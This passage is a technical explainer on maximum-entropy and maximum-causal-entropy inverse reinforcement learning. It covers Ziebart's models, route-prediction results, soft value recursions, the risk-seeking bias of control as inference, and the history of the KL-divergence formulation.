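| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning learns a reward under which the demonstrated routes score better than all others by a clear margin. The two action-based rows use the same learned weights, but the second row gives results for the route with the highest total reward, without using the model's probabilities.

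The maximum-entropy model was best on every measure, and the paper reports that its advantage is statistically significant at the 1% level. But it beat the action-based model by only 1.5 percentage points on distance and 2.6 points on 90% matches. Against the highest-reward route under the action-based weights, the margins shrink to 1.1 and 2.2 points. The same 25 drivers made all 7,403 trips, and 2.2 points is about 165 of those trips. The difference in log-probability is larger. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model made a typical real route almost three times as probable, which matters when a system has to estimate how likely a driver is to use a certain street.

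In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the same researchers raised the results to 82.6% of distance and 61.0% of trips. They added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for every road segment, but they also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so it's unclear how much the extra features contributed. They did not repeat the comparison with the action-based model.

The Google Maps study compared the two approaches in nine metropolitan areas, using four kinds of reward model for both cars and two-wheelers. It measured the share of trips for which the predicted route exactly matched the real one. The two approaches never differed by more than 0.73 percentage points, and the action-based one was ahead in five of the eight comparisons. For cars, replacing the simple linear reward with the most detailed one raised the maximum-entropy model's accuracy from 45.2% to 50.1%. The choice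 of reward model therefore made much more difference than the choice between normalising over paths and normalising at each junction.

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that the algorithm in the 2008 paper computes the expected feature counts only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. They wrote an exact version and tested both on 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, Portugal. The exact version predicted routes better than choosing the shortest route did, while the 2008 algorithm matched about a tenth as much distance as either of those methods. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh results, possibly because the Pittsburgh study considered only reasonably good paths, a restriction that the published algorithm does not include.

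### Random transitions

The taxi study treats the road network as deterministic, so a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. For environments in which actions have random outcomes, the 2008 paper first fixes an outcome for every possible action. The environment is then deterministic and the Boltzmann formula applies, with a separate Z for each set of outcomes. The distribution over paths is the average of these Boltzmann distributions, weighted by the probability of each set of outcomes.

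This average is generally too expensive to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set of outcomes, which gives

P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

A later review, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, calls this treatment approximate. The treatment reweights chance outcomes by their rewards, as if the agent could influence them. Ziebart's 2010 model avoids this by maximising causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes them.

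## Ziebart's 2010 model: maximum causal entropy

An agent in a random environment learns the result of an action only after taking it, so its choices can depend on past outcomes but not on future ones. A program that labels the words of a sentence as nouns or verbs doesn't have this limitation, because it has the whole sentence from the start and can use later words to label earlier ones. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) argue that entropy-based models are inadequate for interactive settings if they ignore the order in which outcomes become known, and they present a version of the maximum-entropy principle that respects this order.

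### Causal conditioning and causal entropy

The ordinary conditional probability of a sequence of actions, given a sequence of states, is a product over steps. Every factor depends on all the states, including later ones:

P(a | s) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | all states, earlier actions)

The causally conditioned probability, written with a double bar, uses only the states up to the current step:

P(a ‖ s) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | states up to sₜ, earlier actions)

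The notation comes from directed information theory, which is applied to communication channels with feedback. The probability of a whole trajectory is P(a ‖ s) times P(s ‖ a), a similar product for the environment in which each state depends only on earlier states and actions.

Causal entropy is the average of −ln P(a ‖ s). It equals the sum of the entropies of the individual actions, each given what the agent has seen by then:

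H(A ‖ S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | states up to Sₜ, earlier actions)

In the toy MDP with a start, a good state and a bad state, action 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.8 and action 2 with probability 0.2. If the agent picks action 1 with probability 0.7, the first step has these entropies:

| Measure | What it counts | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory entropy | Uncertainty about the action and the next state | 1.11 |
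| Causal entropy | Uncertainty about the action before the next state appears | 0.61 |
| Conditional entropy | Uncertainty about the action after the next state appears | 0.45 |

Conditional entropy is the lowest because the next state gives information about the action. An observer who sees the agent arrive in the good state can raise the probability of action 1 from 0.70 to 0.90. Extra information never increases uncertainty on average, so conditional entropy never exceeds causal entropy.

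The choice of entropy measure affects which policy is best. Suppose an agent has no reward and chooses once between a safe action, which always leads to state X, and a random one, which leads to X or Y with equal probability. Maximising trajectory entropy makes the three possible trajectories equally likely, so the agent takes the random action two-thirds of the time. It takes that action 55% of the time if it maximises conditional entropy, and 50% if it maximises causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising trajectory entropy biases the agent towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra entropy from the environment a "bonus entropy", which causal entropy removes.

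### Deriving the policy

As in the 2008 model, the observer looks for the most random behaviour that matches the average features of the demonstrations. Let f(s, a) be the features of one step and f̃ the average totals in the demonstrations. The problem is to

maximise H(A ‖ S), subject to E[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] = f̃

where the action probabilities must sum to 1 in every situation. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) are now fixed inputs, so the observer chooses only the policy, not the distribution over paths.

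Attaching multipliers θ to the feature constraints gives

H(A ‖ S) + θ·(E[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] − f̃) = E[Σₜ (θ·f(sₜ, aₜ) − ln π(aₜ | sₜ))] − θ·f̃

For fixed θ, the last term is a constant. The rest is expected reward plus causal entropy, with θ·f(s, a) as the reward r(s, a). The inner problem is therefore the maximum-entropy reinforcement learning problem at temperature 1.

This can be solved backwards from the last step. In state s, the agent then maximises Σₐ π(a | s)[r(s, a) − ln π(a | s)], which is the single-decision problem again. The best policy is proportional to exp(r(s, a)), and its score is ln Σₐ exp(r(s, a)). Call this score V(s). One step earlier, an action earns its own reward plus, on average, the V of the state it leads to. Call this sum Q(s, a). The agent again faces a single decision, with Q in the place of the reward. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives Theorem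 1 of the 2010 paper:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

At the last step, Q equals the reward. In problems with a fixed horizon, Q, V and π can differ from step to step.

The original proof differentiates the whole objective. This makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of a difference, the expected reward from then on minus the expected sum of the later log-probabilities. The proof then verifies that the recursion satisfies this formula. Gleave and Toyer point out that evaluating the formula directly would mean listing exponentially many trajectories, whereas the recursion visits each state once per step.

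V is the soft value function. The log-sum-exp that defines it is a smoothed maximum, which lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus the logarithm of the number of actions. Replacing the log-sum-exp with an ordinary maximum turns the recursion into value iteration, the method Richard Bellman published in 1957 for finding the policy with the highest expected reward. Ziebart and colleagues call the log-sum-exp "softmax", a name that most machine-learning researchers now use for the normalised exponentials in the policy.

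The definition of causal entropy lets an action depend on the entire past, but the policy in Theorem 1 depends only on the current state and the number of steps left, because the features add up over steps and the environment is Markov. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where the past matters. Ships from the east and the west pass through the same channel, after which the eastern ships turn north-east and the western ones north-west. If the state is only a ship's position, the policy must give both kinds of ship the same probabilities after the channel. These probabilities can differ only if the state also includes where the ship came from.

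Theorem 1 also needs some policy to match the observed averages while giving every action a positive probability. A driver who never crosses a bridge violates this condition. Ziebart and colleagues suggest matching the averages only within a small margin, which in effect penalises large weights.

With an infinite horizon, the causal entropy can be infinite unless later steps count for less. Gleave and Toyer therefore multiply both the rewards and the entropies at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The recursion then has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point.

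### A two-step example

In the toy MDP, leaving the good state gives a reward of 1 whichever action the agent takes, and every other transition gives 0. The backward recursion starts with the good and bad states:

| State | Q, action 1 | Q, action 2 | V | Probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 1.693 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Start | 1.493 | 0.893 | 1.931 | 0.646 |

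In the good state, V = ln(e¹ + e¹) = 1 + ln 2 = 1.693. In the bad state, it is ln 2 = 0.693. At the start, action 1 has Q = 0.8 × 1.693 + 0.2 × 0.693 = 1.493, and action 2 has Q = 0.2 × 1.693 + 0.8 × 0.693 = 0.893. The difference is 0.6, so action 1 is e⁰·⁶ = 1.82 times as likely as action 2.

V at the start is the highest total of expected reward and causal entropy that any policy can achieve. The optimal policy earns an expected reward of 0.587 and has a causal entropy of 0.650 + 0.693 = 1.343 nats, for a total of 1.931 (summed before rounding). An agent that always took action 1 at the start would earn 0.8 but have an entropy of only 0.693, for a total of 1.493.

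Now suppose the reward is unknown, and an observer sees the agent reach the good state 62% of the time. Theorem 2 gives the gradient for the weights, which is again the observed feature averages minus the model's. With a weight of 1 on leaving the good state, the model's average is 0.587 and the gradient is 0.033, so the weight should rise. The averages match at a weight of 1.41, where the agent picks action 1 with probability 0.7. As in the 2008 algorithm, each update needs a backward pass and a forward pass.

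In a random environment, observed averages reflect luck as well as choices. If the agent picked action 1 in 70 of 100 trials but happened to reach the good state 70 times instead of the expected 62, matching the raw average would imply that it picks action 1 with probability 0.83. If it reached the good state 85 times, no policy could match the average. The observer can avoid this problem by calculating the average from the demonstrated choices and the known transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer need the same condition to show that feature matching is equivalent to maximum likelihood, and consider it a reasonable approximation for large datasets.

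### What the model assumes about the demonstrator

The observer maximises entropy to choose among policies that fit the data, but the demonstrator need not value randomness. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, apply the principle to games with very many players, each of whom maximises ordinary expected reward. Policies with the same feature averages have the same expected reward, so the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the players' averages is also optimal for their unknown reward.

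Economists arrived at the same equations by assuming that people always choose the best option, but that the observer cannot see everything that makes it best. This assumption underlies both the recursive logit and dynamic discrete choice, a field that goes back to the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the unseen part of each option's value follows the extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities and the smoothed recursion have the same form as in the maximum-entropy models. An observer who sees only states and actions therefore cannot tell an agent that deliberately randomises from one that responds to something hidden, so it is risky to interpret a fitted temperature as a taste for randomness.

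### Is the problem convex?

In a convex problem, mixing any two permitted solutions gives another permitted solution, and every local optimum is a global one. Ziebart and colleagues describe their problem as convex, but Gleave and Toyer write that their version, with the same objective and the same kind of constraints, is not convex in general. Both statements are correct because they refer to different variables.

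Suppose an agent decides whether to enter a room and, once inside, whether to press a button. The demonstrators press it 25% of the time. One policy that matches this rate enters with probability 0.5 and then presses with probability 0.5. Another always enters and then presses with probability 0.25. Averaging the two policies' probabilities at each step gives a policy that enters with probability 0.75 and then presses with probability 0.375. This policy presses the button 28% of the time, so it doesn't match the demonstrators.

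Averaging the probabilities of whole action sequences works:

| | Enter and press | Enter, don't press | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Second policy | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The average policy enters with probability 0.75 and presses with probability 1/3, which gives the required 25%.

Gleave and Toyer use the step-by-step probabilities π(aₜ | sₜ) as variables, so expected features involve products of these variables, such as the probability of entering times the probability of pressing. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the causally conditioned probabilities P(a ‖ s) of whole sequences. Since P(s ‖ a) is fixed, expected features are linear in these variables and causal entropy is concave. The rule that an action cannot depend on later states is also a linear constraint.

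The convex version has a variable for every combination of a state sequence and an action sequence, which is far too many to handle directly. Anahtarci and colleagues use occupation measures to get a smaller convex problem. These measure how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends this approach to agents whose objective is long-run average reward. According to *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), finding a policy that maximises trajectory entropy is a nonconvex problem even in an MDP, so causal entropy also has a computational advantage.

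For fixed weights, Gleave and Toyer's algorithm finds the exact best policy by backward recursion rather than by following gradients over policies, so it doesn't matter that the problem isn't convex in their variables. The outer problem minimises that policy's score, V at the start minus θ·f̃, over the weights, and is convex whichever variables describe the policy. The convex version of the original problem is still useful in theory because it guarantees that the policy for the best weights solves the feature-matching problem.

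### Prediction as a game against nature

Theorem 3 gives a reason to maximise causal entropy when predicting behaviour. A predictor assigns probabilities to each action as the states unfold, and its log-loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the action the agent took. The worst case is the largest expected loss over all agent policies that match the known feature averages. The maximum-causal-entropy policy is the prediction that makes this worst-case loss smallest. The formula printed in the 2010 paper lacks the minus sign that makes it a loss.

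Chen and Ziebart, in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, give a short proof for the closely related problem of predicting an environment's responses to a known policy. For predicting actions, it works as follows:

1. Under the conditions needed for Theorem 1, the worst-case loss is the same whether the predictor or nature moves first.
2. If nature moves first, the predictor does best by copying nature's policy. Its expected loss is then the causal entropy of that policy.
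3. Nature therefore chooses the permitted policy with the highest causal entropy.

In the toy MDP, suppose we know only that the agent reaches the good state 62% of the time. This fixes the probability of action 1 in the first step at 0.7 but does not constrain the second action. The maximum-causal-entropy prediction gives each second action probability 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.61 + 0.69 = 1.30 nats whatever the agent does in the second step. If the prediction instead gave action 1 a probability of 0.9 in the second step, the expected loss would be 0.72 nats if the agent always took action 1 there, but 2.91 nats if it always took action 2.

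More generally, when the transition probabilities are correct, the model's expected loss is V at the start minus θ·f̃ for every policy that matches the averages, so the expected loss is known in advance. Ziebart and colleagues note that maximising conditional or trajectory entropy and then averaging over future states does not guarantee this.

The guarantee depends on the features. Chen and Ziebart warn that matching too many properties of a small dataset leads to overfitting, while matching too few gives poor predictions. The guarantee also applies only to worst-case log-loss, so another model may predict better on average if the observer has good reason to expect some policies more than others.

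Theorem 3 is about forecasting, and it does not show that an agent should act randomly. An agent in the toy MDP that knows leaving the good state gives a reward of 1 gets 0.8 by always taking action 1 at the start, compared with 0.587 under the maximum-entropy policy. An observer who is unsure what the agent will do should spread probability over several actions, but the agent doesn't share that uncertainty.

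### Three simulated experiments

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on a helicopter controller, a pursuit game and a car-repair problem. They generated all the demonstrations by computer.

Ziebart and colleagues simulated the helicopter with linear dynamics and random disturbances. They added noise to the actions of the best hovering controller to produce five imperfect flights of 100 steps each. They then inferred a cost function from these flights and built the best controller for it. When the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and the cost is quadratic, the soft value recursion has an exact formula, and the resulting policy is a Gaussian centred on the best action.

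The comparison method was maximum margin planning, which also appeared in the taxi study. Its controllers performed poorly on the true cost function. The paper attributes this to the noisy demonstrations, whose features no optimal flight matches under any cost function. The maximum-causal-entropy controller always did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The model's random policy matches the demonstrations' quadratic averages, so it has the same expected cost. That policy is used to infer the cost, but the final controller leaves out the randomness, which can only lower a quadratic cost. This result relies on the true cost belonging to the family that the model assumes.

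The pursuit game had three agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1, and each agent had a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues drew six random sets of these values and computed optimal play for several planning horizons. They made the behaviour random by drawing a horizon at random and taking an action from the optimal policy for that horizon. They trained the models on five sequences of 40 steps and had them predict a sixth. The optimal strategies could be complex. In some games, an evader escaped by helping its pursuer corner a second evader that the pursuer preferred.

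With several agents, the feature averages depend on products of the agents' policies, which makes the problem nonconvex. Ziebart and colleagues therefore fitted one agent at a time while holding the others fixed, though the result might not be the best possible. Even so, the model consistently predicted actions better than a latent conditional random field, which handles random transitions as the 2008 paper does.

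They explain this by the way the older model values an action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

In effect, the latent conditional random field lets the agent choose the next state at a penalty of −ln P(s′ | s, a). If leaving the good state in the toy MDP is worth 5 instead of 1, the maximum-causal-entropy model gives action 1 a probability of 95% at the start, and the random field gives it 80%. As the reward rises further, the probability approaches 100% in the maximum-causal-entropy model but never exceeds 80% in the random field. The random field keeps giving the worse action a substantial probability because that action can also lead to the good state.

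The third experiment used a network of possible car faults. A mechanic tests or repairs one component at a time until the car works. Each action costs the owner money, earns the mechanic a profit and takes time, and the task is to infer how much weight the mechanic gives to each of these. The mechanic sees only test results, not the faults themselves, so the policy depends on the whole history of observations and actions. To create the demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the value of each action under the optimal policy and chose the action with the highest noisy value.

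The model predicted the mechanic's actions better than one that counted how often each action had occurred, even with a tenth as much training data. Its error rate quickly fell to the minimum that the noise allowed. But the counting model did not include costs or car faults, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of modelling a goal than for causal entropy in particular. Of the three experiments, only the pursuit game compares causal entropy with another maximum-entropy model. The paper presents that result as a scatter plot for three agents in six games.

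### The thesis and the 2013 paper

Later the same year, Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), brought the decision, control and game models together. He evaluated the approach on taxi driving, weeks of indoor pedestrian movement and simulated play in random multi-player games. The taxi and pedestrian data added human behaviour, which the conference paper's experiments lacked. But if the road network is deterministic, as in the 2008 study, causal and trajectory entropy are equal, so the taxi data cannot show which is better.

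Heim recommends the thesis for its fuller derivations. It gives the soft value recursion as Theorem 6.8 and devotes two chapters to algorithms. The basic algorithm goes through every state and action at each update, which Heim notes can require a lot of computation in large problems.

The thesis also applies causal entropy to games in which the players' payoffs are known. A correlated equilibrium is a way of recommending actions to the players so that none of them gains by deviating. Most games have many such equilibria. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011) pick the one with the highest causal entropy. The requirement that no player gains by deviating replaces feature matching. The chosen equilibrium again minimises the worst-case log-loss, and a gambler betting on the players' actions at uniform odds can use it to maximise the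 worst-case growth of their money. Unlike the fitting procedure for the pursuit game, this problem is convex, and in games with a finite horizon the algorithm resembles value iteration.

The journal version, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), states the principle more generally, as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In inverse optimal control, the environment is known and the policy is unknown. Chen and Ziebart treat the policy as known and estimate the environment's dynamics from its responses. The same kind of recursion then gives the probability of each response, with a log-sum-exp over responses and an average over the agent's actions.

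## What changes when the environment is random

In Ziebart's 2010 model, the transition probabilities are fixed and only the policy can vary. The reverse KL identity needs the same restriction when actions have random outcomes. Without it, the agent's target distribution favours lucky outcomes as well as good actions. The difference is easy to calculate using control as inference, which treats choosing actions as drawing conclusions from evidence.

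### Optimality variables

Levine adds a yes-or-no variable Oₜ to each step of the decision process. It records whether the step was "optimal", and it has the probability

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

Nobody observes these variables, but they turn rewards into probabilities, so that one can condition on every Oₜ being 1 as if it had been observed. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward may be positive. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this, and it does not change the result when the number of steps is fixed.

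Suppose that, before the evidence comes in, every action is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a trajectory, given that all its steps were optimal:

P*(τ) = P(s₀) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(R(τ)) / Z

In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, the transition factors equal 1 and P* is the Boltzmann distribution over trajectories. In a random environment, P* has the form that the 2008 paper used as an approximation.

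An agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 4 or −10 with equal chance, so its average reward is −3. Subtracting 4 from each possible reward turns 1, 4 and −10 into −3, 0 and −14. The table shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to these three outcomes.

| | Safe | Risky, wins | Risky, loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the evidence | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
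| Probability of "optimal" | 0.050 | 1 | 0.0000008 |
| Probability after the evidence | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.0000008 |

The posterior (the distribution after the evidence) gives the risky action a probability of 0.909, although that action is much worse on average. The inference is correct, but 0.909 is the probability that the agent took the risky action given that things turned out well. That is a poor reason to choose the action.

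### The risk-seeking backup

For longer problems, Levine computes the posterior by working backwards. Let β(s, a) be the probability that every step from now on is optimal if the agent takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the same probability before the agent has chosen an action. The current step contributes exp(r), and the later steps contribute the average of β over the possible next states:

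β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

With Q and V for the logarithms of these two quantities, this becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

V is again a log-sum-exp over actions, apart from a constant that comes from the uniform starting probabilities. The only difference from maximum causal entropy is the treatment of the next state, for which maximum causal entropy uses the plain average Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The latent conditional random field, the weaker model in Ziebart's pursuit game, is also based on the rule with the logarithm.

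In the example, the plain average for the risky action is −3, while the rule with the logarithm gives ln(½e⁴ + ½e⁻¹⁰) = 3.307. The bad outcome barely affects the second value. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 10, the plain average would fall to −498, but the second value would fall by less than a millionth.

Levine attributes this optimism to the posterior conditioning the environment's transitions on success, as well as the agent's actions. Under the posterior, the risky action has a 99.9999% chance of winning instead of 50%. The distribution of starting states also shifts towards favourable ones. This amounts to assuming that the agent can influence chance events, with a penalty that grows as the assumed probabilities move further from the true ones.

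Discounting has the same problem. Levine treats a discount factor γ as a 1 − γ chance at every step that the episode ends with no further reward. If γ is 0.9 and the next state is worth 10, the plain average is 9, which is the ordinary discounted value. The rule with the logarithm gives ln(0.9e¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 9.89, as if the agent could nearly always avoid the early ending.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with a risky path, simplified from a figure in Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a safe two-move route to a goal with a reward of 1, or try a one-move shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state with a reward of −100. On average the shortcut earns −49.5, but its value under the posterior is about 1 − ln 2 = 0.31, because assuming the lucky outcome lowers the value only by ln 2, the negative logarithm of that outcome's probability.

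If the agent collects each reward on entering the state, the sure route is worth γ. The posterior therefore favours the shortcut whenever γ is below 0.31. That is an unusually low discount factor, but the threshold depends on the scale of the rewards and rises to 0.93 with rewards of 10 and −1,000.

### Keeping the true transition probabilities

The repair keeps P* as the target but allows only trajectory distributions that an agent could produce by acting in the real environment. These have the form

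P_π(τ) = P(s₀) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ)

The starting and transition probabilities are now the same in P_π and P*, so they cancel when one logarithm is subtracted from the other:

KL(P_π ‖ P*) = E_π[Σₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) − R(τ)] + ln Z

The average of −Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) is the causal entropy. Rearranging gives

E[R(τ)] + H(A ‖ S) = ln Z − KL(P_π ‖ P*)

The left side is the maximum-causal-entropy objective at temperature 1, and maximising it gives the soft value recursion with the plain average over next states. At any other temperature α, R/α replaces R in the target, and α multiplies the entropy, ln Z and the KL divergence.

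The identity still holds exactly, as in a deterministic environment, but usually no policy brings the KL to zero. As Gleave and Toyer point out, a trajectory that contains a transition of probability ε has probability at most ε under any policy. In the example, the winning trajectory has probability 0.909 under P* but at most 0.5 under any policy.

The best the agent can do follows from the plain averages, 1 for the safe action and −3 for the risky one. The soft value is ln(e¹ + e⁻³) = 1.018, and the agent takes the risk with probability 1 / (1 + e⁴) = 0.018. ln Z is 3.402, so a KL divergence of 2.384 nats remains. The divergence can also be added up outcome by outcome:

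| | Safe | Risky, wins | Risky, loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target P* | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.0000008 | 1 |
| Best policy | 0.982 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Terms of the reverse KL | 2.341 | −0.042 | 0.084 | 2.384 |

(The total is summed before rounding.)

An agent that copied the posterior's action probabilities would gamble 91% of the time, but its gambles would succeed less often than they do under the posterior. Its divergence would be 5.736 nats, and its score would be −2.334 instead of 1.018.

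The charge for a gamble can be calculated separately. For any values V of the next states,

ln Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)) − Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

equals the KL divergence from the true transition probabilities to the ones that the posterior substitutes for them. For the risky action it is 3.307 + 3 = 6.307 nats. Multiplying the posterior's 0.909 by e⁻⁶·³⁰⁷ gives 0.00166, and rescaling this against the safe action's 0.091 gives the 0.018 above. The charge is zero only if all possible outcomes of an action are equally valuable. The posterior is therefore safe to use in a random environment where the randomness makes no difference to later reward, and it goes wrong in proportion to how much luck matters.

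Lowering the temperature makes the two solutions diverge further. The table gives the probability of the risky action.

| α | Exact inference | True transitions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999999 | below 0.000001 |

When the transitions are kept at their true probabilities, an agent at low temperature chooses the action with the highest expected reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Exact inference instead leads it to choose the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Lowering the temperature is the usual way to make a maximum-entropy agent behave more like an ordinary one, but under exact inference it makes the agent more risk-seeking.

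### A lower bound that should stay loose

The restricted minimisation is a form of variational inference, which approximates a difficult distribution by the closest member of a more convenient family. Levine shows that keeping the transitions fixed applies this method directly. The maximum-entropy objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence, which equals ln Z up to a constant.

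Calling the result an approximation can mislead, because statisticians usually restrict the family to save computation and would get a better answer from a larger one. Here, a family that included altered transitions would raise the bound from 1.018 to 3.402, and its best member would be the gambler's posterior. The soft value of 1.018 is exactly the highest score that any policy can reach, so ln Z is the wrong benchmark for judging how well an agent has learned in a random environment.

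Restrictions on the policy, such as a limited network or a partial view of the state, can widen the gap further. A better network or better sensors could narrow that part of the gap, but not the part that comes from the environment.

### Who stated the KL form

Ziebart's 2008 and 2010 papers both maximise an entropy subject to matching features, and neither states its objective as a KL divergence to a target defined by rewards. His thesis likewise presents maximum causal entropy as the principle and justifies it by worst-case log-loss. Recent papers still often trace the whole framework to him. For example, *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) credits control as inference to his 2010 work and to Levine, and then minimises the reverse KL to the posterior.

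Ziebart later used relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, in *Process-Conditioned Investing with Incomplete Information using Maximum Causal Entropy* (2011), which introduced a "principle of minimum relative causal entropy". An investor can use it to decide how to allocate money when the relationships between events and side information are only partly known. The principle therefore concerns robust betting rather than an agent with a known reward function.

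In 2010, Ziebart supplied the substance of the repair, an objective that keeps the transitions fixed. Ziebart and colleagues call the alternative, in which the agent accepts a penalty to ignore chance, "disconcerting". For fixed weights, his derivation maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, which one line of algebra turns into the KL form.

The explicit KL objectives come from control theory. Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2006) studies agents that choose the probabilities of the next state directly. They minimise a penalty for each state plus the KL divergence from the environment's passive behaviour, which is how it moves without control. Their value recursion has the same log-average form as exact inference. In the safe-or-risky example, such an agent could make the coin land on the winning side almost every time, for a KL penalty of about ln 2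 = 0.693. This leaves 4 − 0.693 = 3.307, the value that exact inference gives the gamble.

So the risk-seeking rule is correct for agents that have this power. A robot arm is a plausible example if its motors act on the same variables as random disturbances do. Blumenthal and colleagues explain that, for continuous motion of this kind, Girsanov's theorem equates the KL divergence between controlled and uncontrolled paths with a quadratic penalty on the control. The rule fails for coin tosses, other drivers and anything else the agent can't control.

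Marc Toussaint's *Robot Trajectory Optimization using Approximate Inference* (2009) uses a binary variable at each step with probability exp(−cost), the direct forerunner of the optimality variables. Kappen, Gómez and Opper's *Optimal Control as a Graphical Model Inference Problem* (2012) writes the whole control cost as one reverse KL, from the controlled process to the passive process reweighted by exp(−cost). In the 2012 paper, as in Todorov's problem, the agent controls the transitions themselves.

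In the same year, six years before Levine's tutorial, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar published the restricted version in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*. They minimised the KL to the posterior, considering only processes that keep the true dynamics. Levine says his aim was to give a unified, accessible account, not a fundamentally new view. It is fairest to credit Ziebart with the objective and its solution, the control theorists with the KL form, and Levine with the presentation that most people now learn from.

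Snoswell and colleagues later gave another KL derivation, which supports the model that the 2010 paper replaced. They call the 2008 argument for random environments heuristic and offer a rigorous one. Among all trajectory distributions that match the demonstrated features, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution given by the environment's transitions alone. The solution is P*, with the Lagrange multipliers as reward weights. When all trajectories have the same length, this is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the trajectory distribution of an agent that acts uniformly at random. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method, allows any baseline policy in place of the uniform one.

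The derivation shows that the 2008 formula exactly solves a well-posed problem, but not quite the one an observer of behaviour faces. The candidate solutions include distributions that no policy can produce, such as one that wins a fair gamble 91% of the time. Snoswell and colleagues interpret the solution as a policy that varies over time. In a random environment, this interpretation is valid only if the solution leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, which their constraints do not require.

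### Uncertainty about the environment itself

So far, the environment has been random but its probabilities have been fixed, even if the agent has to learn about them by acting. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that this leaves out the central difficulty of reinforcement learning, which is that the agent does not know which environment it is in and its actions determine what it will find out. Randomness alone does not direct an agent towards what it doesn't know, although Levine lists exploration through entropy among the framework's advantages.

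Their simplest example has N actions with fixed rewards. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N give slightly less. Action 2 gives 2 in one possible world and −2 in another, and we assume the two worlds are equally likely. Trying action 2 once shows the agent which world it is in. On that try the agent gets 1 less on average than from action 1, but half the time it can then get an extra 1 in every later round. Over 20 rounds the expected net gain is 19 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.5, so the agent should try action 2.

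A maximum-entropy agent that plugs in its average estimates values action 2 at 0 and the rest at about 1. With 11 actions and a temperature of 1, it tries action 2 about once in 28 rounds. With 101 actions, it does so once in 273 rounds, although there is still only one action worth testing. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes its other choices less wasteful, but with 11 actions it then tries action 2 only once in about 220,000 rounds.

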